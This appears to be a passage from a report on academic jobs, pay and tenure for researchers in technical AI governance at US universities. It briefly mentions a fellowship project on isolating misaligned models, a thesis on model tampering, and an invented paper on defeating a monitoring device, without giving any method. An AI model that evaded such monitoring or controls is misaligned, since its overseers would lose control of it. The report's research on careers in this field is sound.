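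The advert is undated but refers to a 2024 government report. FutureTech's list in November 2026 still included a very similar post, now called "AI Performance and Predictability". Its other postdocs are mainly in economics and last one to three years. FutureTech offers one-year postdocs only to people who have already secured a later job as an assistant professor, research scientist or research economist. They can spend the year on research before starting that job.

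Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC), an initiative of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, shares its postdocs with other units. Nikos Trichakis and Brian Hedden, a philosophy professor, lead SERC, according to MIT News' *Brian Hedden named co-associate dean of Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing*.

One of the shared posts, MIT's *Postdoctoral Associate* (2025), was on generative AI and reasoning. The Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems and MIT's business school hosted it with SERC. The post was for one year from 2026, with a possible second. The postdoc would spend half their time on projects under professors Sertac Karaman and Eric So, about a quarter on independent research, and about a fifth on SERC's activities, including leading a group of student scholars. Applicants needed a doctorate in computer science or a related field, proficiency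 in Python, and advanced training in experiments and causal inference.

This arrangement gives a hybrid researcher contacts in engineering and business but little time to build a publication record. A quarter of a one-year contract is three months, and the researcher would have to start looking for the next job that same year.

SERC also shares a postdoc with the philosophy department, starting in July 2026. MIT wanted a specialist in ethics or political philosophy who would concentrate on computing and teach the equivalent of two courses a year. Both posts concern the social effects of computing, but the entry requirements rule out philosophers for the first and engineers for the second. SERC has let its partners set these requirements, or at least chosen ones that its partners would recognize.

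The Algorithmic Alignment Group is a more conventional computer science lab at CSAIL, led by the professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell. It studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Stephen Casper, who did his doctorate there and has since taken a faculty post, co-wrote the survey of open problems in technical AI governance and collaborated with the AI Risk Initiative.

Labs like this recruit mainly through doctoral admissions in computer science. Postdocs can apply for general fellowships such as METEOR, which MIT started at CSAIL in 2020 and now runs across the university. It places researchers with host groups for one or sometimes two years. Applicants to these labs compete with applicants from across machine learning, but those who succeed can work on governance under a standard academic title that they won't have to explain later.

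### Harvard's fellowships

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, at the law school, is the university's main center for AI governance. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor who co-founded it, is the faculty director, and Alex Pascal is the executive director. The center takes on academics, recent doctoral graduates and people from government, industry and civil society as fellows for up to a year.

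In its call for 2026–27, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center particularly welcomed people who combine technical and non-technical expertise, and asked them to propose and lead their own research. Two of its priorities fit the definition of technical AI governance well. One was measuring and controlling AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. The other was interpretability, including standards and audit requirements that policymakers could use.

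For scientific research posts, the center encouraged applications from people with a computer science doctorate or equivalent experience, skill in current machine learning software, and first-author publications at computer science conferences or similar contributions. These applicants also had to be able to communicate with non-technical audiences. Research engineers could apply with any three qualifications from a list that included an advanced degree, experience with open models and a record of building research software. A self-taught engineer could meet this standard but would find it difficult to qualify at most university departments.

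The new fellows' projects are less technical than the call. At least four of the 15 people listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* (2026) are computer scientists, but most of the cohort will study how AI affects people, in areas such as religious guidance, empathy and youth safety. Sam Suri, whose project is closest to technical governance, will work with computer science professor James Mickens on isolating misaligned models so that they can't do damage, and on safeguards that use interpretability.

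Fellowships at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, suit policy scholars better than engineers. The school's Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation offered a joint fellowship in AI ethics with the Berkman Klein Center for 2025–26. The center sought applicants with an interest in ethics, public policy and the history of technology, and experience developing frameworks for governing digital technologies. The school's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights Policy has a fellowship on technology and human rights for 2026–27. Applicants submitted a proposal of up to three pages and a writing sample, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights Policy Opens Applications*.

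In *Postdoctoral AI Researchers*, Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, offered three purely technical posts from October 2026, in AI systems, computational neuroscience and computational biology. Applicants needed a doctorate from the past two years, experience training, testing or adapting modern machine learning models, and the ability to use AI coding tools effectively. Kempner didn't require an interest in policy or experience of advising non-specialists.

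Kempner's postdocs work on large team projects and have less independence than some traditional postdocs. In return, they get a salary, benefits and the possibility of staying for three years. Berkman Klein fellows have more freedom but must finish within a year.

### Pay and contract length

| Post | Advertiser | Pay | Length | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegLab pre-doctoral fellow | Stanford University | $34.00–$40.41 an hour | At least 1 year, renewable | Bachelor's degree in a quantitative field |
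| RegLab postdoc | Stanford HAI | Not stated | Not stated | Doctorate; strong quantitative or computational skills |
| Postdoc in the economics of AI | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | $85,000–$90,000 | 1–2 years | Doctorate; economic theory |
| Senior researcher, AI Risk Initiative | MIT FutureTech | Not stated | 1 year, renewable | Five years of applied research |
| Postdoc in AI performance and safety (2024 or later) | MIT FutureTech | $65,000–$75,000 | Not stated | Doctorate in computer science or a related field |
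| SERC postdoc in generative AI | MIT | Not stated | 1 year, renewable once | Doctorate in computer science or a related field |
| Fellow, 2026–27 | Berkman Klein Center | Stipend of up to $75,000 | Up to 1 year | Depends on the project |
| Postdoc in machine learning | Kempner Institute | $100,000 | 1 year, renewable up to 3 | Recent doctorate; modern machine learning |

Pay depends heavily on the employer. Stanford warned that RegLab's pre-doctoral fellows would earn close to the minimum of $34 an hour. At 40 hours a week, that is about $70,700 a year, the middle of FutureTech's range for a postdoc with a doctorate in computer science. FutureTech said of its range, "MIT HR set these salaries, unfortunately". The range may have risen since then.

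Kempner pays $25,000 more than Berkman Klein's maximum, and the real difference is larger because Berkman Klein pays a stipend rather than a salary. Its fellows may have to do their own tax reporting, and they have to check whether they are eligible to buy health insurance through Harvard. Many also get less than the maximum, since the center has little money for stipends and expects fellows on paid sabbatical to bring their own funding. The fellowship is therefore more practical for professors on leave than for recent graduates with families.

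### Who sets the agenda and who can win grants

Ho, a faculty member, directs RegLab, and postdocs propose solutions within its main project areas. Under Stanford's rules, Ho can apply for grants himself, but a postdoc would need a waiver. A research scholar like Bommasani would normally need one too, even though he helps lead HAI's policy group. A new researcher at RegLab gets the support of an experienced fundraiser and access to existing government partners, but works mostly on someone else's questions.

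The staff of MIT's AI Risk Initiative have more influence over what it studies. Its earlier advert offered the senior researcher a chance to start new lines of work as the project grew. But the staff still depend on Thompson, the project's principal investigator. MIT Sloan lists him as a principal research scientist, so MIT doesn't restrict the role of principal investigator to professors. This is encouraging for hybrid researchers who can't find a department. However, Thompson had already been an assistant professor at MIT's business school, so his case doesn't show that someone could reach the same position through research staff jobs alone.

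The senior researcher would draft sections of grant proposals, prepare budgets and report to funders. This work builds useful skills, but a researcher who does it under another person's name may have no grant of their own to show a hiring committee.

Berkman Klein is closer to an affiliate network, in which most people stay briefly and many have another employer. For 2026–27, the center set broad priorities and let fellows propose projects. Fellows had less freedom the year before, when the *Open Call for Fellowship Applications, Academic Year 2025-2026* placed each of them in one of six workstreams under a faculty member, and each group would choose its projects together. The center told applicants not to make individual articles or manuscripts the centerpiece of their proposals, so a recent graduate who needed publications for the job market would have had good reason to hesitate.

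Neither call offered fellows a way to hold grants through Harvard. A visiting professor can usually apply through their own university, but a fellow without another job has no obvious institution to apply through.

### When a project ends

A faculty-led lab can survive the end of a project because the professor's job doesn't depend on that project. The researchers are less secure, but the professor may be able to move them to another grant. If not, they leave with papers and a reference from a well-known academic. RegLab's record suggests that this is the best of the three arrangements for someone who wants a faculty career. But the lab depends on one person, and its governance work can end if the professor retires or changes interests.

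Researchers at the AI Risk Initiative could lose their jobs when a grant ends, leaving nobody to update the database. This is a serious problem because the project's main products need constant maintenance. Another organization could take over, since the initiative publishes most of its work under a license that allows reuse, but it would have to find the money and staff. The members with Queensland affiliations may be able to find work there. The others would have to look for new jobs, probably with more experience running projects than a typical postdoc and fewer academic papers.

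Berkman Klein's full-year fellowships end on 31 August, even if the research is unfinished. Professors return to their universities, and everyone else needs another job or fellowship. This makes the network cheap to maintain, and the center has lasted 30 years. Even so, in spring 2025 the center warned applicants that uncertain funding might force it to shrink or cancel the next cohort.

A fellow's project can continue outside the university. Berkman Klein counts Creative Commons, the organization behind the free copyright licenses, among its early projects, and more recently it helped start the Integrity Institute and the Data Nutrition Project. This route suits an idea that can attract its own donors within a year or so. It would suit a long effort, such as verifying data-centre computing, less well because each new group of fellows would have to learn what the previous group knew.

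### Princeton's combination of models

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) combines these arrangements with few changes. It matches most postdocs to a professor, typically for one year with a possible second, according to *CITP Is Now Accepting Applications for the 2026–27 Fellows Program* (2025). One suggested project, evaluating AI models with limited access to data in connection with EU and New York City law, is very close to technical AI governance. The five postdocs in Princeton CITP's *CITP Welcomes 2026-27 Fellows* include a computer scientist, a sociologist and a political scientist, and the center also hosts visiting professors and pre-doctoral researchers. Angel Hwang, an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, is on both Princeton's and Berkman Klein's lists for the same year. Posts on AI and society need not pay less than technical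 ones. The Princeton Center for Digital Humanities' *Applications open for AI Postdoctoral Research Fellows* (2026) advertised a salary of $100,000 for research on "societal AI" at the university's AI lab, the same as Kempner pays its machine learning postdocs.

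## Which departments give hybrid researchers permanent posts?

Schools of public policy and schools of information seem most willing to give hybrid researchers a permanent or tenure-track post. Computer science departments hire some too, mainly people whose technical publications would qualify them anyway. Centers offer most of the one- and two-year jobs in technical AI governance but can rarely offer permanent ones. MIT has created faculty posts for people who work across fields, each shared by two departments.

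### How a university creates a faculty post

A faculty post usually begins when a department persuades its dean that it needs someone. Teaching is normally the best argument, because a department with more students than its staff can handle clearly needs another professor, and the students' fees help pay for one. A promising research topic is less persuasive on its own, because interest in it may fade in five years, while a tenured professor may stay for 30.

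Once the university approves the post, a committee writes the advert, reads the applications, interviews a few candidates and ranks them. The department then votes, and senior administrators have the final say. Stanford's provost, the university's chief academic officer, controls the number of faculty posts. But under the university's *Appointments, Reappointments and Promotions in the Professoriate*, professors generally hold their posts in departments, or in schools without departments.

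Hybrid candidates can lose out before a search starts. A computer science department short of people to teach operating systems will ask for a systems researcher, and nobody is likely to propose a post on verifying AI agreements unless students already want a course on it.

Degree requirements can also exclude hybrid researchers. Harvard Kennedy School advertised an assistant professorship for fall 2026 whose courses could include data analytics and machine learning. The listing, *Assistant Professor of Public Policy (Jr. Analytics AY26)*, required a doctorate in economics, so a computer scientist without one could not apply, even after years of teaching machine learning.

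Candidates who meet the requirements still face a committee of specialists. Economists may not know that computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and computer scientists may not know which law reviews are selective. A hybrid candidate may also have few supporters in the final vote, since professors often prefer someone who can share their courses and students.

The Kennedy School's general procedure suits hybrid researchers better than that economics post suggests. The school has subject areas instead of departments, and a search begins when the dean and academic deans, after consulting colleagues, see a need for a scholar in some field. Harvard Kennedy School's *Faculty Appointments* lists achievement in applied public policy as a criterion alongside research and teaching, so time spent advising a government should help an application. In *A message from Dean Jeremy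 M. Weinstein*, Weinstein says he put a single academic dean in charge of the appointments committee until summer 2026, with a role in every search. That may make it harder for one discipline to block a candidate.

### What a center can offer

Only five of Stanford's independent institutes can appoint faculty, according to Stanford University's *Faculty and Academic Affairs*. HAI, one of the five, can appoint senior fellows and center fellows. Both may lead grants in their own names, but they don't get tenure unless they also have a post in a department. A senior fellow can get a continuing term, which never needs renewal, but Stanford can end it with 14 months' notice if the money runs out or the institute drops the subject. Center fellows get only fixed terms.

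In 2025, Stanford's Woods Institute for the Environment recruited for a five-year post called *Senior Fellow California Climate and Energy Policy*. Reappointment was subject to funding and performance, and candidates had to meet a standard similar to that for a tenured professor. Anyone who met that standard could probably get tenure somewhere, unless no department covered their subject. Fellowships like this therefore make most sense for people who don't fit a department, including many hybrid researchers.

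Departments still control who supervises doctoral students. In 2020 Stanford's faculty senate voted to admit center fellows to the Academic Council, the body to which most professors belong, but a fellow who wants doctoral students still needs a department's approval. The political scientist Judith Goldstein had argued that center fellows might not have the right interests or training to be a student's main thesis advisor, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate gives Academic Council membership to center fellows* (2020). Weinstein, then a professor at Stanford, replied that departments could judge who was suitable.

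British centers have similar difficulties. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute struggled to hire outside philosophy, and Cambridge's existential risk center got its recent assistant professorships by tying them to a master's course.

### How Stephen Casper got a post at Harvard

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey of open problems in technical AI governance, joined the Kennedy School in 2026 as a tenure-track assistant professor of public policy.

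While doing his doctorate in computer science at MIT, Casper also held a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile for the Singapore Conference on AI, lists both roles in April 2025. On 4 September that year, Casper (2025) announced that he was looking for a faculty job.

Casper seems to have applied to more than one kind of department. On his homepage, he said he would be on the market for "CS and Policy professorships". By early 2026, his profile on the social network Bluesky mentioned only the computer science job market, though he may have left out policy to save space. He ended up in a policy school.

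That winter, the Kennedy School was recruiting two people in technology and public policy. One would apply new technologies to public problems. The other would study science, technology and global affairs, possibly including AI, cybersecurity or nuclear issues, and would be affiliated with the school's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. Academic applicants for either post could have a doctorate in any relevant field, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Technology and Public Policy Search (open rank)* (2025). The salary range for junior and senior candidates was $165,000 to $310,000.

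Casper may well have got the second post, since the Belfer Center (2026) introduced him as new faculty that September. The Kennedy School may not have filled the first post, because it has since advertised a very similar job for a senior professor.

Casper doesn't appear to have done a postdoc, but he was an unusually strong candidate. When he appeared on Liron Shapira's podcast in 2026, having just finished his doctorate, Shapira credited him with 61 papers and 5,000 citations, which few new graduates come close to. His thesis was about model tampering, which involves altering a model's weights or internal activity to see whether it can be made to behave harmfully. He had also written on audits, on how to count the computing used for AI, and on public attitudes to AI governance. A hiring committee of either computer scientists or policy scholars would have been able to judge some of his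 work.

Casper told Shapira that about half his work is on governance. He might give up technical research altogether if safeguards for open models, whose weights anyone can download, improve enough. A policy school could probably accept that change more easily than a computer science department that had hired him to do technical research.

Harvard Kennedy School also lists Casper as a faculty affiliate of Harvard's engineering school. An affiliation like this normally helps a professor find technical students and collaborators without giving the second school a vote on tenure. If that is the arrangement here, Casper has links to both fields, but only the Kennedy School would vote on his tenure.

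### Who else gets hired, and where

| Researcher | Training | Main post | Link to another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Doctorate in computer science | Public policy, Harvard | Affiliate in engineering |
| David Gray Widder | Doctorate in computer science | Information, University of Texas at Austin | None listed |
| Bailey Flanigan | Doctorate in computer science | Political science, MIT | Post shared with computing |
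| Brian Hedden | Doctorate in philosophy | Philosophy, MIT | Post shared with computing |
| Daniel Ho | Law degree; doctorate in political science | Law, Stanford | Titles in political science and computer science |

Widder, like Casper, trained as a computer scientist and found a post outside computer science. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, he was a postdoc at Cornell from 2023 to 2025 and joined the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin in December 2025. Information schools, many of which grew out of library schools, study how people use data and technology. They commonly employ both computer scientists and social scientists.

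Widder needs that mixture. His research draws on more than 110 interviews with software engineers and on fieldwork at NASA, Microsoft and Intel, and he has been analyzing over 7,000 US military requests for AI research proposals. This work is closer to AI ethics than to technical AI governance, and many computer science departments would struggle to evaluate it. In *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (UT Austin School of Information, 2025), he calls the school the "perfect place" to study the role of computing in the world. Three of his new colleagues also work on open-source AI.

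Ho, the law professor who directs RegLab, has a courtesy appointment in computer science, which Stanford gives to professors who contribute to a second department without holding a full post there. Such titles help professors recruit students and collaborators, which partly explains how a lab in a law school attracts postdocs with doctorates in computer science. But Ho already had a permanent post when he received the title, so his career is a poor model for a lawyer seeking a first permanent post in a computer science department.

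None of the five researchers in the table has a main post in computer science, although three of them are computer scientists. Teaching probably explains much of this. A policy school can use a computer scientist to teach its students about AI, but a computer science department has little need for a lawyer who can't teach algorithms.

However, five people are too few to generalize from, and the table omits everyone who applied for similar jobs and failed. Recent postdocs from Ho's own lab followed a different pattern and became faculty in computer science and engineering. Those departments presumably gave more weight to their technical publications than to their work with government agencies.

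Job adverts show a slightly wider range of departments. The University of Michigan's information school advertised a post starting in August 2026 and was especially interested in research on AI privacy and ethics that dealt with regulation or the design of online platforms. UC San Diego's *Assistant, Associate, or Full Professor (Ladder Rank)* is for a post in AI and public policy in a data science unit, open to people with a doctorate in computer science, political science, economics, public policy or several other subjects. Accepting all those degrees lets more hybrid researchers apply, but the committee must then compare people who publish in completely different journals and conferences.

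Nobody appears to count faculty hires in AI governance. Across all fields, the share of US faculty with full-time tenured or tenure-track posts fell from 53% in 1987 to 32% in 2023, according to an American Association of University Professors analysis reported by Higher Ed Dive. A growing field might still gain permanent posts despite this decline.

### MIT's shared posts

In a joint appointment, two departments, or a department and a center, share one academic post. At Stanford, one of the two is always the primary unit, even if the professor splits their time equally. The professor votes in both, and the two units often share the salary and may share responsibility for tenure. HAI can be the secondary unit, so a hybrid researcher who first persuades a department to appoint them could have tenure there and a formal role at the institute.

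MIT has tried to make departments more willing to give hybrid researchers permanent posts. In 2020 its new Schwarzman College of Computing planned 25 extra faculty posts to share with other parts of the university. Department heads sent in 29 proposals, which the provost and deans turned into six themes, according to *Six strategic areas identified for shared faculty hiring in computing* (2020). One theme, on the social, economic and ethical effects of computing, included the regulation of technology. That theme accounted for two of the first five planned searches, one with philosophy and one with the business school.

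A recent search in finance and computing shows how the posts work:

- The new professor's primary appointment would be in the business school's finance group, with a second one in computer science or a related unit.
- Applicants could have a doctorate in either field or in several related ones. Their research had to advance finance through computing, or advance computing through problems from finance.
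- A finance professor and a computer scientist chaired the search together.
- The professor would teach on both sides, but the normal load was two courses a year in total.

MIT's *Tenure-Track Faculty Position* offered $225,000 to $254,000 for nine months, so the business school was willing to pay well for a hybrid researcher. The research requirement would suit technical AI governance well, because a candidate could excel in one field and be useful to the other without having to lead in both.

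MIT had filled 20 of the 25 posts by October 2025. Flanigan holds one of them, and her research on choosing members of the public for citizens' assemblies combines algorithms with political science. MIT has since hired Lindsey Raymond, who studies how new technologies affect jobs and competition and whose economics post is also shared with computing, according to MIT's *School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences welcomes six new faculty*.

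MIT's shared faculty program is good evidence that departments will accept researchers who work between fields if the university provides extra posts, but it has done less for AI governance. MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Shared Faculty* lists 13 of the people in these posts, in subjects from nuclear engineering to music, and none seems to have been hired specifically to work on rules for AI. A department choosing a hybrid colleague will often prefer someone who applies computing to questions it already studies.

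### Serving two masters

Joint appointees often complain about answering to two departments, which can mean attending two sets of meetings and advising two groups of students. Each department may also feel that it gets only half of the researcher's time. The greatest risk comes at promotion, because some universities require every unit involved to approve reappointment and tenure, so one unhappy department can end the arrangement.

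Naming a primary unit reduces this risk, because the researcher at least knows whose opinion matters most. A modest teaching load, like the one in MIT's finance post, also reduces it. An affiliation like Casper's avoids most of the problem but gives the second school little reason to pay for anything.

It is too early to tell whether people stay in MIT's shared posts. The first holders arrived in 2021, so those who started as assistant professors are only now approaching a tenure decision. In its announcements, MIT counts arrivals but not departures, and doesn't compare the holders' research output with that of colleagues in ordinary posts.

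### Hiring several people at once

In cluster hiring, a university recruits several people on one theme at about the same time, usually into different departments. The University at Albany's *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* lists new professors in mathematics, emergency management, cybersecurity, computer science and business, among other subjects. The University of Maryland's AI institute recently added five scholars, including Yu Gan in bioengineering and Ritwik Gupta in computer science.

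A cluster gives hybrid researchers colleagues with related interests from the start, and no department has to create a post for an unfamiliar subject on its own. But each person still depends on their own department for promotion. "AI" is also a very broad theme. Gan, for example, works on medical images and may have little to discuss with someone who studies emergency management.

A smaller cluster on verification might work better, with one person each in hardware security, machine learning, law and international relations. They could write papers together while each did work that their own department recognized. The university would have to persuade four departments to choose the same topic in the same year, which would be hard because each has its own courses to cover. Albany and Maryland have filled posts across departments, but their lists of new staff are no evidence that clusters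 publish more or stay together.

### Falling enrollment in computer science

For years, crowded courses gave computer science departments a strong case for hiring, but falling enrollment has weakened that case. In fall 2025, US enrollment in computer and information science fell at every level of study and every type of institution, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling*. Graduate enrollment fell the most, by 14%, while US enrollment across all subjects grew by 1%. Computer science enrollment was still declining in spring 2026.

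Even if departments lose many students, they may still have more teaching to do than before the boom. The number of computer science bachelor's degrees rose by 48.5% in the five years to 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's annual survey of computing departments, the *Taulbee Survey 2025*. If student numbers rose by as much and then fell by 20%, they would still be about 19% higher than at the start. The 20% is an assumption, and degrees lag enrollment by several years.

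There are also fewer professors to do the teaching. In the departments that CRA tracked over time, the number of assistant professors fell 6.6% in 2025 and the number of full professors fell 5.4%. Departments expected to increase their hiring of assistant professors by about 11.5% the following year, but that forecast may be too high if enrollment keeps falling.

Competition for those jobs will be stiff. Computing departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16.1% more than the year before. A department with only one post may choose someone who can teach the compulsory courses, which it has to run even if few students enroll. That would hurt hybrid candidates more than most. A department trying to win students back might instead want new courses on AI and society, although it could hire a temporary lecturer to teach them.

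Political science departments are unlikely to make up the difference, as they advertised fewer jobs in the first half of the 2025–26 academic year than a year earlier, according to the American Political Science Association's *eJobs Data*. Policy schools have a more lasting reason to hire. Few of their students plan to become programmers, but many will have to regulate AI or use it in government, whatever happens to computer science enrollment. In August 2026, Columbia University's policy school began searching for a tenure-track *Assistant Professor of AI and Data Science for Public Policy* with deep expertise in AI methods.

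## Does governance work count towards tenure and promotion?

At US universities, governance work counts towards tenure mainly when it produces academic publications. A policy report or a year in government usually helps a professor's case but rarely makes up for a lack of papers. Policy schools tend to give more credit for public influence than computer science departments or law schools. Britain has no tenure, but its national research assessment gives departments a financial reason to value research that changes policy.

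### How a US tenure review works

An assistant professor can use only part of the usual six-year probation to build a case for tenure. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences normally expects to finish a promotion review by the end of the candidate's second-to-last year of appointment. Collecting letters and votes can take most of a year, so a project that needs five years to produce results will probably be too late. Universities often allow extra time for a new child or a serious illness, and Harvard offered its junior faculty an extra semester or year during the pandemic. A researcher considering a secondment to a government institute should ask whether the time away will count towards their probation.

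The review starts with a dossier, in which the candidate describes their research, teaching and service and includes their main publications. How much an item can count depends heavily on which heading it goes under. The School of Public Affairs at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (2021) has traditionally given research 40% of the weight, teaching 40%, and leadership, service and outreach 20%. If a professor there spends a year advising a regulator and lists it as outreach, the work can only improve their score on that last 20%, however good the advice is. If they also write a journal article about what they learned, the article counts as research.

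Next, the department asks scholars elsewhere for letters assessing the candidate. In *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers*, written for the Computing Research Association (CRA), Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) recommend four or five letters for a promotion and complain that some institutions demand far more. Letters are a particular problem for hybrid researchers. A cryptographer can judge a verification protocol but not the accompanying treaty analysis, and an arms control scholar has the opposite difficulty, so each may write a lukewarm letter about half of the candidate's work. Many departments also want evidence of national or international prominence in one discipline, which Amato and colleagues acknowledge interdisciplinary researchers may lack.

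They strongly recommend that universities accept some review letters from researchers in industry and government. That would help in technical AI governance, where many experts work outside universities. But an AI company's employee may be biased when evaluating someone who audits AI companies.

The department's tenured professors then read the file and vote. The file usually goes next to a school or university committee, then to the dean and the provost. People at these later stages often come from other fields, so they rely on the letters and the department's summary. A good summary might explain what the candidate contributed to a paper with many authors. Amato and colleagues recommend that the department write down how it will judge an interdisciplinary candidate by the standards of the candidate's own field. A hybrid researcher would benefit from getting this in writing when they are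 hired, because the department may have a different chair six years later.

Some universities also give a center a formal role in reviews. In Maine, the Margaret Chase Smith Policy Center's *Criteria for Re-Appointment, Promotion, Tenure, and Peer Review* (2017) have a four-person committee review staff who hold faculty appointments. The researcher's home department chooses two members, and the other two come from the center or another suitable department. This includes people who understand policy work in the first discussion, though they can't outvote the home department.

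### What the criteria reward

Computer science departments often describe their standards in general terms. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* call for excellence "in both teaching and scholarship" and describe service as highly valued. Swarthmore is a small liberal arts college, so teaching probably matters more there than at MIT or Stanford. The University of Maine's *Criteria for Faculty Evaluation, Reappointment, Promotion, & Tenure* (2021) requires "contributions toward achieving the goals and objectives of the Computer Science faculty" and of the wider university. Wording this general allows governance work to count, but the candidate has to persuade computer scientists that it is good computer science.

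The CRA guidance is more specific, although no department has to follow it. Amato and colleagues treat work on technical standards mostly as service, along with advising governments. They want departments to take such service seriously, but an assistant professor who spends three years on a standards committee shouldn't expect that work to replace research. If the same professor invents a new test for the standard and publishes it at a conference, the publication should count like any other.

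*Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written for deans and provosts, lists datasets, benchmarks and open-source software among the high-impact ways to share research. It also gives law briefs as an example of an interdisciplinary product. However, Amato and colleagues' longer guide warns that software can be widely downloaded without making a significant intellectual contribution. A candidate therefore needs letter writers who can explain what was new about a dataset as well as how many people use it.

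Policy schools give more weight to public influence, but they also want academic publications. The University of Washington's Evans School of Public Policy and Governance accepts that research with public impact can take longer and may not lead to a paper. Under its criteria, however, testimony and policy reports "cannot substitute for academic publications, manuscripts, data, or code". The school does consider them part of a candidate's scholarship, which is better for the candidate than counting them only as service. The rule also helps hybrid researchers because it groups data and code with academic publications.

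The School of Public Affairs at Arizona State University values research impact in both the scholarly literature and the practice of public affairs. It also emphasizes what professors produce after they arrive, so a new professor with many publications from a doctorate or a government job would still have to produce a good deal more.

Boston University's *Department of Political Science Expectations for Tenure and Promotion* (2023) recognizes reports, such as those for NGOs, as scholarly work "in some cases", so a candidate can't know in advance whether their report will count.

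Law schools generally look for a few long articles in law reviews. Students edit most of these journals, so publication doesn't usually mean that other scholars have checked the work, which makes outside letters important. Law professors also write many of their articles alone, so a committee may not know how to judge a short paper with eight authors. At Harvard Law School, getting hired may be the harder step. The school has historically made few junior appointments, but with promotion in mind, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard moves to a tenure track for appointing professors* (2010).

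Papers with dozens of authors are common in AI governance, but they are risky for junior researchers everywhere. The 27-author paper on verifying international agreements is useful to anyone entering the field, but an author in the middle of the list may get little credit for it. The order of names is little help, because some areas of computing list authors by contribution, some put the senior author last, and theorists list them alphabetically. A statement of who did what can help, particularly if one person designed the framework or wrote a whole section. Writing a survey also takes a junior professor's time away from new research, and a committee may regard the survey as a summary of other people's ideas.

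### One record, three departments

The following example is an illustration, and the candidate is invented. Suppose that an assistant professor studies how to check what data centres compute, and has five outputs to show for it:

| Output | Computer science department | Policy school | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper on detecting undeclared training, as first author | Full research credit | Research credit, if letters explain why it matters for policy | Little credit |
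| Conference paper on defeating a monitoring device, as third of eight authors | Partial research credit | Partial research credit | Very little credit |
| Law review article on inspectors' powers, as sole author | Little research credit | Research credit, perhaps less than for a peer-reviewed article | Full research credit |
| Technical report for a regulator, which then changed its rules | Service, unless the report contains new technical results | Supports the research case but can't replace a paper | Mostly service |
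| Public dataset of chips' power use | Research credit if other researchers use it | Research credit | Little credit |

The computer science department would probably count three of the five as research, and the law school only one. The policy school could find some value in all five but might well want more journal articles before granting tenure.

This candidate may have worked as hard as any colleague and still look unproductive to two of the three committees. In some areas of computing, a doctoral student can publish several papers a year, so two conference papers in six years would be a very thin record. One law review article would also be a thin record at a law school.

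The candidate could improve their record while still doing governance work. A peer-reviewed paper describing the dataset would help in computer science and probably in the policy school. The regulator might also let the candidate turn the report into a journal article. But both papers would take time, and the regulator would gain nothing from the journal article.

### How interdisciplinary researchers fare

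Research on interdisciplinary careers is fairly limited, and *Interdisciplinarity dilemma* describes earlier findings as mixed on how scientists fare in them. The three most useful sets of results here all come from other sciences.

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015; journal version 2017), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, found that scientists who did more interdisciplinary research published fewer papers but got more citations. The study covered almost 900 scientists at US research centers and their 30,000 articles, according to Leahey (2018), in *Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*.

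Publishing fewer but more cited papers is awkward for someone on a tenure clock, because a committee can see a shortage of papers immediately, while citations take years to accumulate. Leahey (2017) explains in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* that the main obstacle to publishing more was planning, coordinating and carrying out the research, and that peer review was less important. If the same is true in AI governance, a more sympathetic committee would solve only part of the problem. Hybrid researchers would also need more time, or colleagues who already know the other field.

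The sample came from research centers, which makes it more relevant to AI governance than a sample of ordinary departments. But computer scientists publish faster than most scientists, and law professors publish more slowly, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in AI governance.

Peer review may still matter, and its outcome seems to depend on what makes a paper interdisciplinary. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) studied papers at submission, which avoids the usual problem of studying only accepted papers. Their abstract on the same work, *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*, separates a paper's topic from the knowledge it draws on. Hindi (2025), in *Does interdisciplinarity pay off?*, reports that drawing on knowledge from several fields was associated with success in publishing,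 but covering a topic that crossed fields was not.

For a hybrid researcher, this suggests using ideas from one field to answer a question that people in another field already study. A paper that uses cryptography to audit a machine learning model has an obvious audience at a machine learning conference, while a paper half about chips and half about treaties might not satisfy reviewers in either field. But the study covered physical science journals, so the results may not apply to computer science conferences. They apply even less to law reviews, where students choose most of the articles. The study also can't show that a paper's mix of fields caused its success or failure.

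The most worrying evidence is about how long people keep publishing. In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They measured how interdisciplinary each person was at the start by the share of references in their early papers from outside the paper's main discipline. They treated a career as over after five years without a publication.

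Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% of researchers had stopped publishing by year eight, while it took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary researchers to stop. The most narrowly disciplinary quarter also stopped earlier than the moderate group.

Berkes and colleagues note that eight years is close to when someone who has done a postdoc might face a tenure review. The timing fits the idea that tenure committees push interdisciplinary researchers out, but the study doesn't test that idea. People who stop publishing may have taken good jobs in industry or government. The data also come from PubMed, a mostly biomedical database, so a biologist who moved into computer science might appear to have stopped publishing. That error would probably affect the most interdisciplinary researchers most.

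There are other reasons not to apply the eight-year figure to AI governance. Biomedical researchers depend heavily on one funder, the National Institutes of Health, and often spend years as postdocs. Berkes and colleagues caution that other sciences may differ. Nobody seems to have followed a comparable group of AI governance researchers, and the field is too young for a 20-year study.

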